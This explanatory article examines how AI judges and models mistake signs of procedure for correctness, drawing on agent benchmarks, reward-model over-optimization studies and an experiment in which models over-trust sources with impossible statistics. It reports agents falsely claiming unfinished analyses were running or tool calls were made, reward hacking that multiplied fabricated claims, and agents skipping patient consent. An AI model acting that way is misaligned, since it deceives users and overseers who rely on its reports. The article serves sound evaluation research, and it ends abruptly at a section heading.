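# When AI models and AI judges mistake following a procedure for being right

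## When following a procedure is evidence that a conclusion is right

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now often used to weigh sources, grade other models' work, and supply the scores on which those models train. In any of these roles, an LLM can accept a conclusion because the text around it cites a standard, describes a respectable method, or reports a check. These signs of procedure often accompany right answers, but their value as evidence depends on how often they also accompany wrong ones.

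*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that run code and other tools on their own, on image analyses from published biology. One task was to count puncta, small bright droplets, inside cell nuclei. OpenAI's agent Codex followed the standard procedure. It outlined the nuclei with an established program, smoothed the images, searched for bright peaks above the background, and kept each connected patch that met its size limits. It delivered tables, annotated images and a methods file. An AI model graded the procedure against an expert checklist and gave it 0.87 out of 1, but the result scored 0.02. Codex reported an average of 1.2 droplets per nucleus in the unmutated cells, where the reference count was 36. Its detector kept isolated droplets but discarded the dense clusters that contained most of the droplets. Codex had set the thresholds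 that determined what was kept once, and never checked them against the images.

### Correct, valid, compliant

A conclusion is *correct* if it is true or, for a task, if the agent actually did it. A step is *valid* if it supports what the author concludes from it. *Procedural compliance* means that the agent carried out the prescribed steps, whatever the result. *Apparent compliance* means that the text cites, describes or displays a procedure, whether or not anyone carried it out. Codex complied almost fully but was not correct. Its invalid step was to infer "not a droplet" from "below my threshold".

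An agent can also reach a correct answer by an invalid route. In *ClinLens* (2026), a test of agents on clinical data analysis, only 83 of 194 correct answers came from a workflow that passed every check. In 55 of the other 111, the first thing to fail was the identification of the clinical episodes under study, so the agent got the right answer from the wrong cases. Other violations are less harmful. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent that was required to use a calculator tool for all arithmetic but correctly added 248 and 259 without it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent succeeds but skips a serious rule.

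In another BIABench run, the agent appeared to follow the procedure but never finished the analysis. It had to measure how far a protein had moved into the nucleus in 96 wells of cells. It wrote a complete 211-line script, then ended its turn by saying the analysis was still running and would continue automatically. Nothing was running, and the agent never produced the required file. The grading model read the script and gave the procedure 0.80.

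In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, 667 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome without breaking a rule.

| | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | An agent obtains the permissions and evidence it needs, then reaches every outcome the patient's case requires (*BABA-Bench*) | An agent runs a standard pipeline and undercounts droplets thirtyfold (Pan and colleagues) |
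| **Not compliant** | An agent skips the required calculator and still adds correctly (*Willful Disobedience*) | An agent promises to finish an analysis and never runs it (Pan and colleagues) |

Apparent compliance can appear in any of the four cells, so it has no cell of its own. The two runs in the right-hand column got process scores of 0.87 and 0.80, and a reader could not have told from those scores alone that only one agent had done the work.

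### How a verdict becomes a training signal

An LLM judge is a language model that scores, compares or accepts another system's output. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues describe its usual forms in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The judge picks the better of two answers or grades a single answer, and in either case it may be given a reference solution. They found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

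Zheng and colleagues also caught GPT-4 making an arithmetic error while judging two answers to a math question. The question was what five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45 cost together, and one of the answers was 295 dollars. GPT-4 correctly wrote out the subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and declared that answer accurate. When they asked it the question without the candidate answers, it gave the right total, 280. So GPT-4 could solve the problem and showed every step, but seeing the wrong answer still led it to add the subtotals incorrectly.

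Many judges work from a rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. The one in BIABench has 105 yes/no items. A critical item counts three points, a major one two and a minor one a single point. Whether the agent chose a method that can separate touching objects is critical; a draft figure legend is minor. The score is

$$\text{process score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the items passed}}{\text{total weight of the items the judge could decide}}$$

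This score is designed to be independent of the final number, which a separate outcome score compares with the published result. The judge agreed with a cell biologist on 87% of the items that both decided. But it passed 27% of the items that the biologist had failed, and half of the failed items on questions about the choice and use of tools. Pan and colleagues observe that on such questions, for instance whether the agent had read its settings off the image or typed in defaults, the judge tends to give credit based on the agent's account of what it did.

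A reward model is a model whose scores developers use to train another model or to choose among its outputs. The model being trained is called the *policy*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources for the score. The first is people, who compare pairs of answers so that the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The second is an AI judge, which can make these comparisons instead. The third source is a program that checks the output directly, by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with a known one.

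Reinforcement learning turns the score into behaviour. The policy writes several answers to a question, the reward model or judge scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Then the loop starts again with another question. In the standard version the policy π maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

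where r(x,y) is the score for answer y to question x. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the model that training started from; the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift and β sets the price. Everything the policy learns about quality during this stage has to come through r. A flawed evaluator, as Wang and colleagues point out, may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Nothing in the formula then favours the proof, and the fabrication may well be easier to produce.

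### What a careful-looking method is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply it to research that looks convincing, and the same form serves for any sign of procedure, or cue:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

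The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures all the evidence that the cue provides. If it equals 1, the cue provides no evidence.

Suppose a model writes 200 answers and half of them are correct. A careful-looking method appears in 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an answer that shows the method has a 75% chance of being correct. Now suppose training teaches the model to display the method nearly always, so that it appears in 85% of the wrong answers, but the model gets no better at the task.

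| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that show the method | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong answers that show the method | 30 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Chance that an answer is correct if it shows the method | 75% | 51% |
| Chance that an answer is correct if it lacks the method | 12.5% | 40% |
| Share of all answers that show the method | 60% | 87.5% |

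Looking careful is no longer evidence that an answer is correct, because wrong answers now look just as careful. Correct answers look the same as before, so somebody who studies only those will never see the change. Kamitani and Shirakawa's central point is that good work nearly always looks convincing, so the value of a convincing appearance as evidence depends on how often bad work looks convincing too.

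BIABench comes close to a real example of this. A biologist reviewed 20 runs and found that the agents failed only 4% of the critical checklist items. Almost every run looked professional, so a professional look could not distinguish good runs from bad ones. Across all scored runs of the main comparison, process and outcome scores correlated at 0.29 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none), and at 0.09 when runs with near-zero outcomes were excluded. The biologist's process scores correlated with outcome at −0.03. With only 20 runs, that estimate is imprecise (its 95% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.31), but the biologist gave the five runs with the worst outcomes process scores between 0.74 and 0.82.

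Judges can also misapply the rule by ignoring the starting odds or by treating related cues as independent. If a task is so hard that only one answer in ten is correct, the same cue, with its ratio of 3, raises the chance of correctness to just 25%, so most answers with the careful-looking method are still wrong. A cited standard, numbered steps and a reported check, each with a ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27 if they were independent, enough to raise a 50% chance of correctness to 96%. But if the model has learned a style in which all three appear together, the combined ratio stays at 3.

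Following a procedure is strong evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers can rarely be produced that way. A proof accepted by a proof-checking program is close to the strongest case, because an invalid step stops the program. Kamitani and Shirakawa reserve the word "oracle" for independent verifiers that a fake cannot easily pass. Better presentation does not add evidence in the same way, because information about the truth comes from the primary data. Polishing cannot add to that information, and neither can a judge that reads only the polished version. In the droplet task, comparing the delivered tables with the reference count revealed an error that reading through the run would have missed.

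### What happens when the cue earns the reward

Suppose the judge in the invented example rewards every answer that shows the careful method. The share of rewarded answers climbs from 60% to 87.5%, which looks like progress on a training chart, but half of all answers are still wrong. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

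A policy can earn the reward by carrying out a method that works, in which case correctness rises along with the cue. It can also write the sentences that the method would have produced without carrying it out. Whether training favours the first or the second depends on whether the judge can tell them apart and on which is easier for the policy.

A cue can stop being useful simply because it becomes easy to produce, with no reward model involved. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI help, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and the study does not establish cause, but the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning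 conference. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) measured how closely workers on an online platform tailored their proposals to each job. The average score was 5.16 before language models arrived and 11.88 for proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool, and tailoring likewise stopped working as a signal.

Training can quickly push a model the same way. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the reward was how far a model shifted a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, one small model's shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. On one test set, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Being persuaded by that model was therefore much weaker evidence that it was right at the end of training than at the start.

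Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave this kind of decline a measured curve. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell, which they call over-optimization. When the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, the gold score follows

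$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β (unrelated to the β above) is the rate at which the gain erodes. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and by d = α/β has lost everything it gained. Random error in the proxy would not explain this: if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly but would never turn down.

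More preference data softened the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out by how much, with a larger gold model. The attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K passes log M, further optimization buys nothing and risks harm. The logarithm makes the remedy expensive, since squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Both studies use a model as the standard of truth, so they show how a policy exploits the gap between two models. The gap between a reward model and actual people may have a different shape.

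### When the procedure is part of what was asked

Before prescribing a drug, a doctor checks for contraindications, which are conditions or other medicines that would make the drug dangerous. If a doctor skips the check and the patient happens to have no contraindications, the prescription is correct, but the doctor has still done the job badly. The check is part of the job, so a judge is right to give credit for it.

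*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has AI systems audit real hospital records and checks both whether their verdicts are correct and whether they took prohibited shortcuts. One scenario asks whether a patient's kidneys suffered acute injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A "no" requires a baseline level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys fail, and at least two later readings within the window that show no qualifying rise. An agent that stops after the first reading may well be right about the patient, but it lacks the evidence required for a "no". Across 16 systems, accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. It fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when correct verdicts counted only if the system had taken no prohibited shortcut.

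Consent is a clearer example of a requirement that matters for reasons other than evidence. Of the 921 runs in *BABA-Bench* that reached every required outcome, 254 broke a procedural rule. In 164 of those, the agent lacked a necessary permission, most often the patient's consent. Consent is no evidence that the outcome is right, so no likelihood ratio applies to it, but the agent still owes it to the patient to get it.

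A rough test of whether a step matters in itself is to ask whether the person who set the task would complain if the result were right but the step were missing. The patient would, while a biologist with an accurate droplet count would have much less reason to. Some steps matter both as evidence and as requirements. The second creatinine reading guards against a missed rise, and the audit standard also requires it. A judge should then give separate marks for meeting the requirement and for being right, and the first should not raise the second by more than the likelihood ratio allows.

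Even when following a procedure deserves credit for its own sake, an agent should get credit only for the steps it carried out. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), some of the weaker agents claimed to have completed tool calls they had never made, so a patient could believe that a pharmacy had refilled a prescription when it had not. The patient would see the same message either way, and the difference is visible only in the trace, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The benchmark therefore checks the tool calls in every conversation.

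## How models weigh a source that describes its method

A model that combines reports from several people usually has no trace to inspect. It receives an estimate and perhaps a sentence about how someone arrived at it, and that sentence shows only apparent compliance. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials to measure how far such a sentence moves a model's own estimate, and whether it still moves the estimate when the accompanying statistics cannot be right.

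### A chat thread with four sources

In each trial, the model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number. In the venture capital version, an investment team wants to know the share of customers a start-up keeps. A senior partner offers a gut feeling. A colleague passes on one figure from a bank and another from an executive at a different company. An in-house analyst reports the result of a statistical model. The partner then asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. In a marketing version, the number is the return on an advertising campaign, and in a public health version, it is the share of a county's residents who have an infection.

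The analyst is the focal source, the one whose influence the experiment measures. The analyst's message takes one of six forms:

| Form | What accompanies the claim of 75% retention |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only the remark that it came from a model |
| Method only | 18 months of sales data, 2,400 accounts, a correction for comparing several customer segments |
| Method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
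| Method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Misplaced jargon | Technical terms from an unrelated kind of analysis |
| Misplaced jargon, statistics | The same terms, with a measure of fit that has no bearing on the estimate |

A confidence interval shows how far sampling error could have moved an estimate. For 2,400 accounts and a rate of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The impossible interval is more than 50 times narrower, which would require about eight million accounts.

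The flaws in the other two domains take more knowledge to spot. The marketing analyst ran an experiment across 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a permutation test, which compares the real division with all the others, cannot give a p-value below 0.00029. The public health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical data. Both measurements are too noisy to correlate that strongly, and the highest published values are around 0.87. The valid version of the message differs only in reporting a correlation of 0.71.

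To measure the analyst's pull, Pradhan and Goley use what they call the Source Preference Index (SPI):

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three. Suppose the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. A model that answers 46% has an SPI of 0, one that answers 65% has an SPI of about 0.66 (19/29), and one that answers 75% has an SPI of 1. The index measures how much the analyst's figure influences the model's estimate. It cannot measure accuracy, because the start-up is invented and has no true retention rate.

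### What moved the estimate

The six main models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, a plausible method with valid statistics raised the SPI by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. The increase ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.67 in OLMo. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest changed the SPI by only 0.018, and whether the partner spoke as a senior figure or a peer made no difference.

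Technical vocabulary alone, in the form of misplaced jargon, added almost nothing to the analyst's influence on the models' estimates. OLMo was a partial exception. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the most credible source instead of giving a number, OLMo picked the analyst in 78% of the threads with misplaced jargon and statistics, compared with 9% when the analyst made a bare claim.

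Impossible statistics were much more effective than jargon at increasing the analyst's influence. Valid statistics added some influence beyond that of the method description alone, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much. That figure is an average, and the results differed widely between domains. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, where 25% would be equal weight. It covers every pattern of agreement among the sources, including those in which other sources agreed with the analyst.

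| Model | Venture capital: method only | with impossible statistics | with valid statistics | Public health: method only | with impossible statistics | with valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 74 | 84 | 75 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 44 | 66 | 76 | 88 | 84 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 43 | 48 | 51 | 68 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 46 | 62 | 61 | 76 | 69 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 40 | 44 | 55 | 65 | 63 |
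| OLMo 3.1 | 35 | 51 | 65 | 74 | 95 | 90 |

In venture capital, where simple arithmetic exposes the flaw, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave almost no more weight to a source that added the impossible interval than to one that only described its method. In public health, all six models gave the analyst more weight for a correlation of 0.97 than for a believable 0.71. A higher correlation normally means the analyst's model is better, and they treated 0.97 that way. In marketing, similarly, impossible statistics had as much influence as valid ones or slightly more.

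### The same claim on its own

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could recognise the flaws at all by showing them only the analyst's message and asking them, as statistical reviewers, to look for problems. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the useful measure is how often a model named the specific flaw.

| Model | Venture capital | Marketing | Public health |
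|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 97% | 0% | 75% |

Another LLM judge decided whether the model had found the right flaw. It agreed with a human on 95 of 100 reviews and was stricter than the human on the other five.

The marketing case therefore cannot show that models fail to use a skill they have, because they mostly lacked the skill. Their failure was also partly excusable, since the analyst never mentions a permutation test in the message, and an ordinary test based on the reported confidence interval would give a p-value even smaller than 0.00003. The clearest evidence of an unused skill comes from the public health case, where every model except GPT-5.4 usually caught the inflated correlation on its own, yet gave the analyst extra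 weight for it in the thread.

Another study supports the view that models can appraise methods when that is their task. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well when measured against domain experts, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes misunderstood technical terms that describe methods.

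The thread differs from the lone message in two ways, though. It adds three competing sources, and the task is to give an estimate, whereas the reviewer's task was to find flaws. A person who has to produce a number before a meeting may not check anyone's confidence interval either. So the drop could come from the added sources, the change of task, or both.

The three Claude models rarely questioned the statistic in their chains of thought. They did so in 15% to 29% of trials in venture capital threads with the impossible interval, and in 1% to 6% of trials in the other two domains. When they did raise a doubt, they still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of the venture capital cases and in at least 84% of the others. These rates are rough because the judge that labelled the reasoning agreed only moderately with a human about what counted as questioning. GPT-5.4 is missing because OpenAI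 does not release its raw reasoning.

In one public health trial, Opus wrote that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, meaning the analyst's model had learned the quirks of its own data. It then cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the analyst most. The analyst had said 10.5%, and the other sources averaged about 2.8%. Opus answered 8.5%, an SPI of 0.74.

### How much trust an impossible number should cost

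Favoring the analyst is reasonable. The partner has only a hunch, and the colleague has two second-hand figures with little or no explanation of how they were produced. The analysis of 2,400 accounts is the best evidence in the thread, assuming it was actually carried out. Pradhan and Goley accept this, and say the mistake is failing to check the numbers against the method. They argue that a source with impossible statistics deserves no more trust than a source with no statistics.

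Bayes' rule suggests a stricter standard. Suppose a plausible description of a method makes the analysis three times as likely to be genuine as made up. Suppose also that an impossible interval appears in one genuine report in 100, through a slip, and in one made-up report in 20. The likelihood ratio for such an interval is then 0.2, which lowers the odds that the analysis is genuine from 3 to 0.6 and the probability from 75% to about 38%. If honest slips were four times as common, the ratio would be 0.8 and the probability would fall only to 71%. In both cases, the source should have less influence than the method description alone would have given it.

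No model did this in any of the three domains, by the measure of influence in the table above. Opus and Sonnet came closest in venture capital, where they removed the extra influence they had given the analyst for the statistics, but still gave the analyst as much influence as when it only described its method.

By the same reasoning, endorsing a source after doubting it can be reasonable, because an analyst who misprints an interval may still have the best estimate in the thread. The important question is how far the doubt shifts the model's answer, and it often shifted it very little. In one trial, the analyst put retention at 49% while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the interval suspicious but decided to give the analyst significant weight, and settled on 52–55%.

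The starting odds also depend on where the description appears. Few colleagues would invent 18 months of sales data in an office chat, so a described method is decent evidence there. On an anonymous website, the same sentence takes no effort to write and is weaker evidence. Pradhan and Goley tested only the office setting, but they warn that a manipulator could use the same wording to steer a model that gathers evidence automatically.

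### Warnings and checklists

If a model can find the flaw when asked, an obvious remedy is to tell it to look. Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One told the model to evaluate all sources critically, and had little effect on trust in the impossible statistics. Another told it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent with one another. This reduced trust in the impossible statistics, with the largest drop for Opus (0.24 on the index), but it also reduced trust in the valid ones, by 0.03 to 0.17 across the six models.

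The last addition to the prompt was a checklist of the exact checks needed, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed: whether the precision fits the sample size, whether a correlation exceeds what the measurements allow, and whether the method suits the study. A real developer would have to know the flaws in advance to write this list, so it tests the most that prompting could do. The next table gives the SPI with and without the checklist.

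| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Gap between valid and impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

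The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, so they became better at telling the two apart. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompting produces blanket scepticism is therefore too strong for the checklist, although Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did lose trust in valid evidence, and Sonnet's loss was severe. The checklist failed differently in Qwen and OLMo, which gave the analyst more weight whether the statistics were valid or impossible, as if being told to examine statistics had made any source with statistics more prominent.

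A likely reason for the lost trust is that an instruction to look for problems makes the models more suspicious in general, including of sources that don't deserve it. In the reviewer test, they found fault with every valid message. Prompting also worked poorly against a different bias. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested favoured left-leaning and centrist news outlets because of the outlet's name, even after the experimenters swapped the names between articles. Telling the models to avoid bias did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

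### What the models represent internally

Because Qwen and OLMo have downloadable weights, Pradhan and Goley could look for the missing check inside them. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. They trained each probe on one domain and tested it on another, so it could not succeed by memorising the wording of one thread. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

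In the full thread, both models carried a general signal for whether the described method suited the task, and a probe for it scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The density of technical terms doesn't explain this result, because a classifier that used only that density usually did worse than chance in a new domain. The models carried a weaker signal for whether statistics were present, which a probe could detect fairly well. They had no comparable signal for whether the statistics were valid, meaning that the numbers were possible, and a probe for this scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing.

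Pradhan and Goley describe the validity signal as suppressed because probes could separate valid from impossible statistics when the models saw the claim alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. Even with the lone claim, a probe trained on venture capital tended to label the public health examples backwards, and they counted a consistent reversal as successful separation. A probe trained and tested only on venture capital threads also identified the impossible interval in OLMo almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), despite the three competing sources. The information was therefore present in that domain, but in a form that did not carry over to the others.

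A model can also represent the quality of evidence without reporting it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their internal states indicated the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim on a four-level scale, but the grades the models gave when asked did not.

Reading a property from a model does not prove that the model uses it, so Pradhan and Goley applied causal tracing. They scrambled the model's encoding of the analyst's description, which changed the answer, and then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the original answer. The description mattered most in the earlier layers, and its effect then passed to the position where the model writes its answer. The results by layer were almost identical for valid and impossible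 statistics. A separate analysis of Qwen found no components that pushed the answer away from the analyst when the statistics became impossible.

Describing the method had a large effect when no other source agreed with the analyst and almost none when most did. Some of this is arithmetic, because the estimate has little room to move when most sources already agree with the analyst. Still, a well-phrased description of a method has the most influence when no other source supports the result.

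These tracing experiments made the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought. They show which answer it leans toward before it reasons, but not whether a long chain of thought would rely on the same internal pathway. The available evidence does not suggest that reasoning fixes the problem. Pradhan and Goley tested the three Claude models and Qwen with reasoning on and off, and the blind spot for numbers appeared in both settings. In Qwen and OLMo, the signal for a suitable method was weaker after reasoning than before it, and the general signal for valid numbers was still missing.

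Reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers did little to make OLMo more sensitive to impossible statistics. OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of its training. The difference in influence between a suitable method and misplaced jargon was 0.44 in the version trained on example answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. The difference between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest, but did not test, that models get little practice at noticing inconsistent statistics because published statistics are nearly always consistent.

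### People and irrelevant science

People also give research credit for looking scientific. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that made no sense there, containing an equation from an unrelated paper. The extra sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average. Graduates in the humanities and social sciences rated the altered abstract 6.6 points higher, while those in mathematics, science and technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Having read more research papers did not reduce the effect.

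Weisberg and colleagues found something similar in 2008 with explanations of psychological effects. Novices and neuroscience students found bad explanations, which merely restated the result, more satisfying when they opened with an irrelevant remark about brain scans. The remark did not make bad explanations more satisfying to experts, and it made them like good explanations less. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 participants. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* describes an experiment in which pictures of brains added nothing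 to the effect of the text.

The models resemble the people in these studies only partly. Eriksson's equation and the brain scans were irrelevant material. Their closest counterpart in the chat threads is misplaced jargon, which most of the models ignored, but the models were swayed by a relevant method with bad numbers. Expertise reduced the effect among people, whereas several of the models had the necessary expertise, as the reviewer test shows, and did not apply it. Pradhan and Goley say that people stop being impressed by precision once it is recognisably impossible, but they ran no human group, so nobody knows how a busy investment team would have answered the same thread.

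An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), seems to point the other way. It gave models real web pages that supported opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Scientific references and a confident tone had a neutral or negative effect on how convincing the models found a page, and the page's relevance to the question mattered much more. The two results are compatible because web pages differ widely in how directly they address a question, while all four sources in the chat threads answered exactly the question asked, so the description of the method was the main thing that set one source apart.

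### Statements that only sound scientific

In the chat threads, a method earned trust only if it fit the task. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found that credibility also depends on whether the vocabulary fits the speaker. Guan attributed obscure, meaningless statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had rated the statements as more credible from the scientist, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, but six models mostly preferred the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements as equally meaningless ones in the vocabulary of physics, most of the models switched to the scientist, mainly because they found the spiritual leader less credible than before. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the reversal may not hold for other statements.

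Another of Guan's experiments separates what a source says about its method from how well the method works. Two villagers forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. The models then judged claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens were behind a fever, and gave more credence to claims that the better forecaster endorsed. That advantage was 5 to 18 points smaller on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster credited a river spirit than when the same person described reading a marked post in the water, even though the forecasting record was identical. Some adjustment is reasonable because skill at careful measurement might carry over to judging what causes a fever, but the models had no evidence that the forecaster used either method beyond the forecaster's own description.

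Older models also overestimated the depth of empty language. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) compared how GPT-4, several smaller models and 198 people rated vague statements written to sound deep.

A false claim can also seem credible because it starts from true premises. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate a statement's scientific credibility from 0 to 100. The statement began with kin selection, the established idea that evolution can favour helping one's relatives, and went on to claim that ethnic groups have genetic interests which migration erodes. The conclusion does not follow, because members of an ethnic group are not kin in the sense the theory requires. In November 2025, two fast versions of xAI's Grok, accessed through the programming interface, gave the statement 70 and 75. Versions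 of the same models that reasoned before answering gave it 50 to 54, and most other models gave it between 15 and 40. All the models rated a statement of basic evolutionary theory near 100 and a long-refuted claim near 0.

Those controls show that the fast Grok models knew some biology, but Scarso and colleagues did not test the ethnic claim without its opening premises, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the credibility came from the real science. The scores also depended on whether the model was used through the programming interface or on the web. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the programming interface, but on the web it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web runs but gave it 25 through the programming interface.

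Measurements of this kind therefore apply to particular versions of a model, and developers have since released stronger models than any that Pradhan and Goley tested. Guan's study doesn't cover these newer models either, since it used models such as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Among the models Pradhan and Goley tested, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were the best at ignoring the impossible interval, and the checklist improved their discernment the most. More capable models may continue to improve at this. In public health, though, the same three still gave the analyst extra weight for a correlation that was too good to be true.

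## Whether a model's own steps and self-checks support its answer

Most current models write a chain of thought before they answer. This working can run to thousands of words and often contains remarks such as "let me double-check". It could support the answer in three ways, any of which can hold without the others. Writing the steps may have helped the model compute the answer. The steps may be valid as written, so that a person could follow them to the same conclusion. Or the steps, and the rechecks in particular, may justify more confidence than the answer alone would.

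### Altering, cutting and replacing the steps

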